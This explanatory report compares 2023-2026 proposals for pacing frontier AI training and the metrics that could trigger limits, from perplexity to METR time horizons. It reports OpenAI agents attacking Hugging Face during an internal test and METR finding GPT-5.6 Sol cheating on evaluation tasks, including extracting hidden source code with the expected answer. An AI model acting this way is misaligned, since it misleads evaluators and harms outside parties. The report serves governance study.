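# When frontier AI training may continue under a pacing regime: the evidence required and who decides

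## What would a pacing regime slow, and which regimes have been proposed?

Pacing artificial intelligence (AI) means limiting how fast its capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without halting all progress. It concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far, and the few companies able to build them. Until recently, the idea appeared mostly in research papers. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI developers signed a letter asking the US government to help prepare for pacing. On 30 November, OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published principles for pacing within hours of each other.

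Most of these proposals let training continue, but at certain points the developer must show that safety has kept up, and somebody judges whether it has. The proposals differ on when this review should happen and who should judge. The choice of timing depends on how developers build frontier models.

### From pretraining to release

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. The run occupies a large cluster of chips for weeks or months. Before it starts, researchers run smaller experiments to choose the model's design and mix of data. The pretrained model can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer rewards the model for succeeding at tasks,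 often while it uses tools such as a code editor or a web browser. One pretrained model can go through many rounds of RL, and its abilities can change with each round.

Next, the developer's staff usually start using the model in their own work. This is called internal deployment, and it can happen before or without public release. The model may write the company's code, run its experiments or test its other models. Public release, if it happens, comes last. The company can sell access over the internet, which it can later restrict or withdraw, or it can publish the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), which nobody can withdraw once they are out.

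In practice the stages overlap. Developers test models during training, and a model in internal use may already be helping to build its successor before it is released to customers. Much of the argument for pacing is based on this second overlap, because recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI to build more capable AI, doesn't require a release. In "full" RSI, no human takes part.

A decision point is a moment at which work may go on only if the developer meets stated conditions. The main candidates are the start of pretraining, the start of RL, the first internal use, the first use of the new model in research on the next one, and release. A regime could also add decision points within a long training run. Choosing among them is difficult because evidence and danger tend to grow together. Before pretraining there is no new model to test, so an examiner can look only at its predecessor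 and at the developer's plans and security. By release the examiner can test the model itself, but the company may have been using it internally for weeks, and a thief could have copied it. Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, reported that Anthropic had postponed its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay at the earliest of these points. The company said it wanted to improve its protection of model weights and its alignment work (making a model behave as its developers intend), and it could start on both before the new model existed.

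### Pacing, a pause, a ban and a release rule

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that under pacing, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He wrote that this does not mean halting training or technical progress. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines pacing the frontier as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear within a jurisdiction. These definitions differ in at least one case. Under Amodei's, a developer whose safety work ran well ahead of its models could go as fast as it liked. The AI Futures Project's definition would control the date itself, although the project's preferred option regulates risk instead.

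A pause stops work on more capable models for a period, regardless of what evidence the developer can show. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In September, he had explained why he favours slowing down now but saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. Today's models can do both, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

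In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it bound every relevant party. The question is fair, because the objection about authoritarian states would no longer apply and only the other two objections would remain.

A ban forbids a class of AI system and sets no condition for lifting the prohibition. US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* that Casar renewed his call for the bill on the night of Amodei's November essay, arguing that merely slowing development is not enough.

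A release rule governs what reaches customers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which predates both of Amodei's pacing essays, proposes one. The government could block or deter the deployment of a model that poses catastrophic risks, with civil penalties tied to the developer's global revenue and rising with repeated violations. The rule would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Developers would also have to test their models and keep them secure, but the government could stop only deployment.

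Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, endorsed Amodei's September call to slow down, but then described something closer to a release rule. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports him as saying that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Such a rule would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, because the attack happened during an internal test.

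In practice the categories overlap. A pacing rule works as a pause for as long as no developer can meet its conditions. Amodei opposes a pause, yet his September essay put a full pause at the top of a ladder of four possible agreements with China, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* recounts.

Regulators must also choose what to slow. The AI Futures Project lists several possible targets, including the measured capability of frontier models, the computing power (compute) that a company devotes to research, the use of AI in AI research, and the results of a risk assessment. Slowing one may not slow the others. If a government made companies spend all of their compute on serving customers, frontier training would stop, but human researchers would go on finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. Companies might also stockpile training data before the rule took effect.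 A regime can therefore meet its chosen target while doing much less to slow the AI progress that worries people.

### The parts of a conditional scheme

Rules that let work continue on conditions must specify five things: what triggers the conditions, what evidence the developer must then produce, who checks that evidence, who decides whether the work may continue, and what happens to a developer who continues without permission. The trigger can be a measured capability, a failed test, or the start of a training run.

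The same body may examine the evidence and decide whether training continues, but proposals often name an examiner without saying who decides. An outside evaluator who works at the company and has staff access to its systems may conclude that the safeguards for a training run are inadequate. Unless somebody has the authority to act on that conclusion, the evaluator can only report it, and the run will continue.

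Amodei's first essay compared outside evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Critics focused on what consequences the evaluations would have. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf seems right on this narrow point. A company under heavy commercial pressure can tolerate an unfavourable report more easily than a fine or an order to stop, so the comparison with banking holds only to the extent that the law provides for such a fine or order.

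### Coordinated pausing, 2023

The first scheme to work through all of these parts at length came three years before the current debate. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, when tests for dangerous capabilities were new. They asked what developers should do if a model failed one. Their answer has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to design biological weapons.
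2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause the developer contains the model, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls.
5. Work resumes only when the model and its safeguards reach certain safety thresholds.

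Despite the name, this is closer to pacing than to the general moratorium others called for in 2023, because a test result starts each pause and further evidence ends it. The pause is broad, though. Developers stop training runs in progress and hold off on scheduled runs and fine-tuning, the smaller-scale training that follows pretraining, including RL from people's ratings of a model's answers. They also restrict access to similar models that customers already use. That is impossible once a company has published the weights, so participants would have to keep the weights of their frontier models private. Alaga and Schuett were less certain whether developers should stop doing related research as well as stop publishing it.

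The third step is the most demanding because a company would have to halt its own work over something a competitor found in the competitor's model. The rationale is that models built in similar ways at a similar scale are likely to have similar abilities. But Alaga and Schuett left open how similar two models must be, and they noted that a company lagging behind might welcome a pause, or try to trigger one, to catch up. The 2026 proposals avoid this problem by attaching conditions to each developer's own models or use of compute, but they lose the early warning that a competitor's findings would provide.

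The same five steps can run under very different authorities, and Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

- Developers test and pause voluntarily, under public pressure, and each decides for itself when to resume.
- Developers sign a contract to pause. An outside auditor runs the tests, the developers watch one another and decide together when work may restart, and a breach brings contractual penalties.
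- All of them hire the same auditor, who tests every model, notifies the others of a failure and gives permission to resume.
- The law requires tests and pauses. A regulator can investigate and impose fines, and it decides on resumption after hearing the auditor's recommendation.

Alaga and Schuett prefer every other version to the voluntary one, because nothing in it reliably ensures that developers comply, and a single company that stays out might be enough to cause severe harm. The contract is more binding, but a developer could pay the penalty and carry on. Alaga and Schuett think the single auditor comes close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what companies might accept, but they acknowledge that companies would hesitate to give one body power over decisions worth millions or billions of dollars.

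Alaga and Schuett do not propose a value for the danger threshold, which they call one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme. A threshold that is too low would trigger an intrusive measure too often, while one that is too high would miss dangerous models. The threshold for resuming raises a similar difficulty, and they suggest setting it higher than the threshold for stopping, with harder and more varied tests. They also cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though respondents may have had quite different thresholds in mind for "sufficiently".

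### The letter of July 2026

The short letter "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, did not try to fill that gap. Its signatories, 1,224 of them by the day after publication, write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say society may need the option to buy time, but each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

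The signatories ask for the ability to slow down, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They do not specify which capability should trigger a slowdown or who would order one. This made the letter easy to sign. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. A count on the evening of 28 July showed 546 signatures from Anthropic (roughly a tenth of its workforce, based on LinkedIn's figures), 350 from OpenAI, and 199 from Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Musk's company was notably absent.

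The request is so general that signing it does little to show which specific measures a signatory would accept. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collected some of the signatories' comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become sprawling. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

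Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, criticized the text from the other direction, as too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about a bridge the way AI experts disagree about the chance of catastrophe, the authorities would close it at once. He also doubted that security measures or oversight, two of the things the signatories want more time for, would help once recursive self-improvement began in earnest. His objection applies to every conditional scheme, because if no safeguard can be sufficient beyond some level of capability, then no evidence should permit training beyond that level, and the right policy is a ban.

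### The proposals of August and September 2026

About a week after the letter the AI Futures Project tried to supply some of the missing mechanism. The group assumes that the US federal government does the enforcing, since Washington can bind American companies without waiting for a treaty, and it offers four options, all of which it describes as tentative:

- The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, including those of models in internal use. It is meant as a stopgap until the government has something better.
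- The second fixes how companies divide their compute, for example at least 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish.
- The third limits which models may help with AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- The fourth sets a ceiling on risk, for instance less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with independent assessors estimating whether each company stays below it.

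The group would introduce them roughly in that order, starting with the simplest, and would choose only one of the second and third. Only the fourth makes continued progress depend on showing that it is safe. Under the pause, the compute shares and the age limit, a developer with excellent safeguards would face the same restriction as one with none. The AI Futures Project considers this a drawback because it gives a company no reason to adopt a safer but less efficient method. But it also protects companies, because a government cannot easily use a uniform compute share to punish one that it dislikes. A risk estimate would be easier to misuse in this way, since it is a judgment and bias in a judgment is hard to prove.

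The AI Futures Project uses as its trigger a milestone it calls Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. The group is confident that aggressive pacing would be good at roughly that point. Its members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think starting aggressive pacing now would be clearly good and others think it would be neutral or weakly good, but all favour trying a moderate version immediately so that governments and companies learn how to do it.

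Amodei's first essay followed in September. He had changed his mind about the speed of progress because AI had begun to speed up AI development across the industry, and because he had seen from the Hugging Face incident what a more capable group of agents with similar faults might do. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to its systems and staff. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

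Amodei's outline of a conditional scheme is most specific about the examiner, who would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments and would look at the training process as well as the finished model. It leaves companies and governments to agree on the limits on progress. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate.

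The magazine itself argued that the result would be a cartel, with the rules protecting Anthropic from competition because established companies can afford heavy compliance costs and newcomers cannot. The concern has some force even though Amodei's later proposal exempts smaller companies, because a challenger would face all the rules once it reached the frontier and began to threaten the incumbents. How much that would deter challengers depends on the cost of compliance, which the outline gives little basis for estimating.

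### The principles of 30 November 2026

Amodei's second essay turned the September plan into a five-principle outline for legislation. He wanted compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to the Spanish-language outlet Diario TI.

The first would require developers to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally, as well as at release, and to report serious incidents. Under the second, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If they found an unacceptable risk, regulators could block training, internal use or release. The third would make embedded evaluators compulsory. The fourth is a speed limit against full recursive self-improvement. During a waiting period, initially set at 60 to 90 days,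 a developer could not use a much more capable model to advance the next one, except for safety work.

Under the fifth principle, which deals with pacing itself, the authorities could prevent a model's training or deployment if the model passed a capability threshold and its safety had not improved to match. According to Diario TI, Amodei prefers this to caps on computing power and would have a qualified agency set the thresholds, for which he proposes no values.

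The second principle lets the state stop a training run when examiners have found a danger. The fifth lets it do so when the developer has failed to meet the standard set for its model's level of capability, even if no test has yet revealed a specific harm. The fifth therefore puts more of the burden on the developer and depends more heavily on thresholds that do not yet exist.

In thezvi's view, the early principles are sound but lack "teeth". He asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough, and he worries that a company that wanted to game them could do so easily. The power to block a run partly addresses this, because a regulator could refuse to let the run proceed on an inadequate report, but only if it could tell that the report was inadequate. Amodei would also keep existing liability for harm, so a company that complied with the new law but failed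 to take reasonable care could still lose in court. He would let states go further than the federal rules in most areas.

OpenAI published its own statement hours later. Its first principle, unlike anything in Amodei's essays, proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI well beyond human ability. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far enough beyond their understanding. On this view, good alignment alone would never be enough to allow a developer unlimited progress. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques increased and as people themselves became more capable.

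The second principle is a familiar conditional scheme, in which a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. At the first threshold it would concentrate on monitorability, which is how well people or other systems can detect what a model is doing and why. It gives this priority because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

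OpenAI does not say where the first threshold lies, who would verify the safeguards, who would give permission to proceed, or what would happen to a company that proceeded without permission. It says "society must answer" the question of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Diario TI observes that the plan relies on standards agreed between companies and gives government no specific role.

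OpenAI nonetheless makes a practical case for shared standards. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards, and it says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A company in that position has good reason to want a common threshold, and equally good reason to want someone other than its competitors to confirm that they are respecting it. The statement does not assign anyone to do this.

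### The schemes side by side

A dash in the table marks a part the proposal does not specify. Most of the dashes fall under the trigger and the consequence, and no proposal gives a measured capability level at which work would have to stop.

| Scheme | Trigger | Evidence | Examiner | Decision-maker | Consequence of going ahead regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett, 2023 | A frontier model fails tests for dangerous capabilities; failing mark: — | Analysis of the failure, new safeguards, harder tests; passing mark: — | Developers or a third party if voluntary; otherwise an auditor | By version: each developer, developers together, the auditor, or a regulator | By version: public pressure, contractual penalties, or fines |
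| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | — | — | — | — | — |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Roughly the point at which AI replaces human software engineers | By option: none (pause), compute records, age of models used in research, or risk estimates | Third-party or government auditors with extensive internal access | US federal government | Enforcement by government; size of penalties: — |
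| Amodei, September 2026 | Limits for companies and governments to agree; values: — | Adherence to safety commitments; alignment of models and training processes | Embedded evaluators | The company itself at the first step; companies and governments later | Voluntary first step: — |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Start of training or internal use, release, and capability thresholds; values: — | Risk assessments, test results, safety that matches capability | Agencies or licensed third parties; embedded evaluators | Government authorities | Authorities can block training, internal use or release; liability for careless harm remains |
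| OpenAI, November 2026 | Successive capability thresholds, based partly on perplexity; first limit: — | Sufficient safeguards, with monitorability first | — | — | — |

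## How would anyone know that a model had reached a threshold?

To set a trigger, regulators or companies would have to choose something to measure and a value at which work stops. There are six main candidates: the compute used in training, perplexity, indexes that combine many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), the length of task a model can complete, tests for particular dangerous abilities, and estimates of how much AI research AI itself performs. Ideally the measure would give a warning before the danger arrived, rise as the danger rose, and be hard for a developer to manipulate. None of the six meets all three criteria. Broadly, examiners can measure compute and perplexity early and precisely, but both are at best loosely related to the harm a model could do. Tests for dangerous abilities measure that harm much more directly, but they come later and their results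 are easier to dispute.

### Training compute

A regulator can know a model's training compute, counted in floating-point operations, more reliably than any other measure before training begins. A common rule of thumb for estimating it is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's weights) by the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on), and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁵ operations, the level at which Anthropic's proposed deployment rule starts to apply. An auditor can check the developer's figure against the number of chips in the cluster and how long they ran.

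Developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how quickly this efficiency improves, and its figures are higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. If efficiency tripled every year, for example, a training run of 10²⁵ operations two years from now would produce a model that needs nine times as many today. A regulator who wanted the threshold to keep matching the same level of capability would have to cut it to a ninth of its original value over those two years, but nobody knows the true rate well enough to schedule the cuts in advance.

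From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, studied internal data at Anthropic, whose models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. A regulator watching only compute would therefore not have noticed the acceleration.

It is also unclear which compute to count. Reinforcement learning, generating synthetic training data with an older model, and letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers all use compute, and all can raise ability outside the pretraining run. Compute is therefore probably more useful for choosing which runs to examine closely than for setting the point at which work must stop.

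### Perplexity

Perplexity measures what pretraining has achieved, whatever the developer spent on it. During pretraining a model reads text and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The examiner takes some text that the model has not trained on and notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

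perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N] )

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1.

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 0.693 and 1.386. These average 1.04, and the exponential of 1.04 gives a perplexity of about 2.83. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Developers often report the average itself, 1.04, and call it the log-perplexity or the cross-entropy loss.

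The score depends on how the software splits text into tokens. The probability of the whole text above is the product of the four numbers, or 1/64. Suppose another developer's software splits the same text into two longer tokens, and its model also gives the whole text a probability of 1/64. The second model's average negative logarithm is 2.08 and its perplexity is 8, almost three times the first model's, even though both predicted the text equally well.

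Counting bits per byte removes this difference. A probability of 1/64 corresponds to 6 bits, because 64 is 2 to the sixth power. If the text is 12 bytes long, both models score 6/12, or 0.5 bits per byte, however many tokens they used.

Two laboratories could still both report 0.5 bits per byte and have models of quite different ability. The score depends partly on the test text, since computer code is more predictable than a novel. A model also scores better if it can see more of the preceding text, and better still if its training data resembled the test or accidentally included it.

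### OpenAI's published scores

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could share and disclosed several years of scores for the company's own models. The test text comes from OpenAI's internal codebase. The table gives the scores he discussed and that of a Microsoft model, which Microsoft later tested on the same text. The last column converts each score into the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

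| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

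Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's underlying abilities and that later techniques such as RL mostly draw them out. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could make good use of written step-by-step reasoning, and striking abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. Benchmarks become less informative as models approach full marks, but he expects progress in pretraining to stay informative, even if AI did most of the research. He thinks AI could produce a rapid succession of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up with the fastest progress this would allow.

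He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can monitor and understand AI behaviour well enough. The essay has the same gaps as OpenAI's principles of 30 November. It also does not settle what safety milestone would lift the limit or how to measure that milestone, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters.

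A developer can measure perplexity throughout pretraining and can often forecast it from smaller runs, so a perplexity limit could stop a run before it finished. That is a large advantage over testing the finished model. But Pachocki lists four weaknesses, and two seem to me serious enough to rule out perplexity as the only trigger.

The first is that perplexity does not measure gains made after pretraining. Letting a model reason at length before answering makes it far more capable but leaves its perplexity unchanged. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's own scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have stopped very little in that time, while OpenAI's models learned to reason and to work as agents. The flat stretch may be partly an artefact, because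 OpenAI changed its tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) after GPT-4. If the series does not correct for the change, longer tokens would make the newer models look worse than they are. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, also worries that the graph's shape comes from the measurement. thezvi doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of test text is small.

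The other serious weakness is that scores are hard to compare across laboratories. Microsoft could place MAI-2 on OpenAI's scale because it uses the same tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called that access a special case, and suggested that laboratories might need to report bits per byte and would need different test sets. A neutral body could perhaps hold a secret collection of text and run every company's model on it, but the companies would have to trust it with their base models.

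Pachocki also concedes that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest achievable score, since some of the text is inherently unpredictable. If the lowest achievable score were 0.5, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove 16% of the avoidable error, but an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove 31%. Equal falls would therefore represent larger and larger gains in ability as scores approached the minimum, which is where a regulator most needs to detect them.

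It is also unclear how much the breakthroughs in mathematics owed to better prediction, because almost everything about the models was improving at once. Even if better prediction did cause them, nobody forecast which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki says he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A limit in that range would be a guess about where danger begins, though perhaps a sensible one. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers say that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests, but according to thezvi it has not named a specific alternative.

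### Capability indexes

An index puts many benchmarks on one scale, so examiners can compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* jointly estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from the scores. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high ability estimate, and a benchmark that only strong models pass gets a high difficulty estimate. When models approach full marks on one benchmark, researchers can add a harder one and keep the same scale.

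The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.1 (uncertainty range 151.3 to 155.1), GPT-5.2 Pro 155.1 (153.0 to 157.2) and GPT-5.3 Codex 156.2 (153.7 to 159.7). A legal limit of 155 would fall inside all three ranges, so an examiner could not say with confidence which model crossed it first. But the three models were released within about eleven weeks of one another, so the uncertainty would have shifted the decision by a few months at most. An error of that size is tolerable if the limit is set well below the level at which models become dangerous.

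A bigger problem is that a model could improve sharply at finding security holes but hardly at all elsewhere, and its average score would rise only a little. The AI Futures Project suggests weighting an index towards risky abilities such as automating AI research. Examiners can compute an index for a partly trained or finished model, but not before training starts, because the model has to attempt the benchmarks.

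In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis objects that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. This is a strong objection to rules about speed, such as a limit of ten points a year or a waiting period that applies only to a "much more capable" model. It is a weaker objection to a fixed ceiling, which only requires the scale to rank models correctly. Measures of speed can also disagree. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four metrics it examined.

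### Task length

METR's time horizon has a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a person. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. A ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours, or that it can do everything a person does in a working day.

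In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same setup. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts:

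| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

A regulator with a limit of 40 hours, one working week, could have used the same test runs to find the model either well below the limit or far above it. With task length doubling every four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about a year and a half of progress.

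None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. That may well have been correct, but it was an expert judgment that a company or regulator could have disputed if they disliked it.

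METR has since updated the test, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. In reporting the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles about every 3.6 months, according to The Information, as cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The models did much worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

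The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizon greatly overstates what models can do in real research. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. Between June and October, he says, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart. If he is right, a limit on task length would stop work earlier than the danger from automated research justifies. The limit might still be about right for hacking, where a model can often check whether its attack has worked.

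Measurements may also come too late to show when a model reached a threshold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models and warns that, because METR has limited capacity, it may measure a model some time after release or not at all. A regime that relied on this measure would need far more testers, with access to models before internal use began.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

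Developers' own safety policies mostly use thresholds for particular abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies as of December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, most often for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for instance, if it can give a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Eight policies included conditions for halting development.

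To test for this, a developer can run an uplift trial, in which some novices attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. It can also compare the model's answers to expert-written questions with the experts' own answers. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with novice trials and a public biology benchmark, and also tested whether the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen. Such evidence bears directly on the harm that a regulator wants to prevent, but trials with people take time, and someone must still judge whether the help was "meaningful". Companies disagree about how much to leave to judgment. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds for their flexibility, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores.

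The policies typically provide for tests during training, before deployment and afterwards. Tests need repeating because a model that fails a task with the prompts and tools the testers gave it might succeed later with better tools or a little more training. Testers can also look only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Pachocki has warned that the next transformative abilities may be ones OpenAI is not testing for, which is in effect an argument for keeping a general measure alongside the specific tests.

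### How much AI research AI performs

If the main worry is recursive self-improvement, regulators might want to measure it directly. The AI Futures Project's trigger is the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than give up AI. No company will face that choice, so an examiner would have to infer the company's preference from interviews and records.

METR's study at Anthropic tried to measure the effect on the speed of progress instead. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own benchmark index gave 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed how uncertain that share was. In informal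 polls, staff guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

A legal trigger set at a twofold acceleration would fall in the middle of these ranges. The estimate depends on the baseline, and METR noted that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Infobae reports that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. A change in speed shows up only after several models have appeared, and by then the company has already been using them in its research.

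Access to unreleased models makes a large difference to this judgment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change in speed. Adding unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from 1.7 times to 1.9. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the study that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. When a threshold uses a word like "dramatic", the company and an outside reader can look at the same numbers and disagree about whether the policy requires any action.

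### Why the trigger must come before the danger

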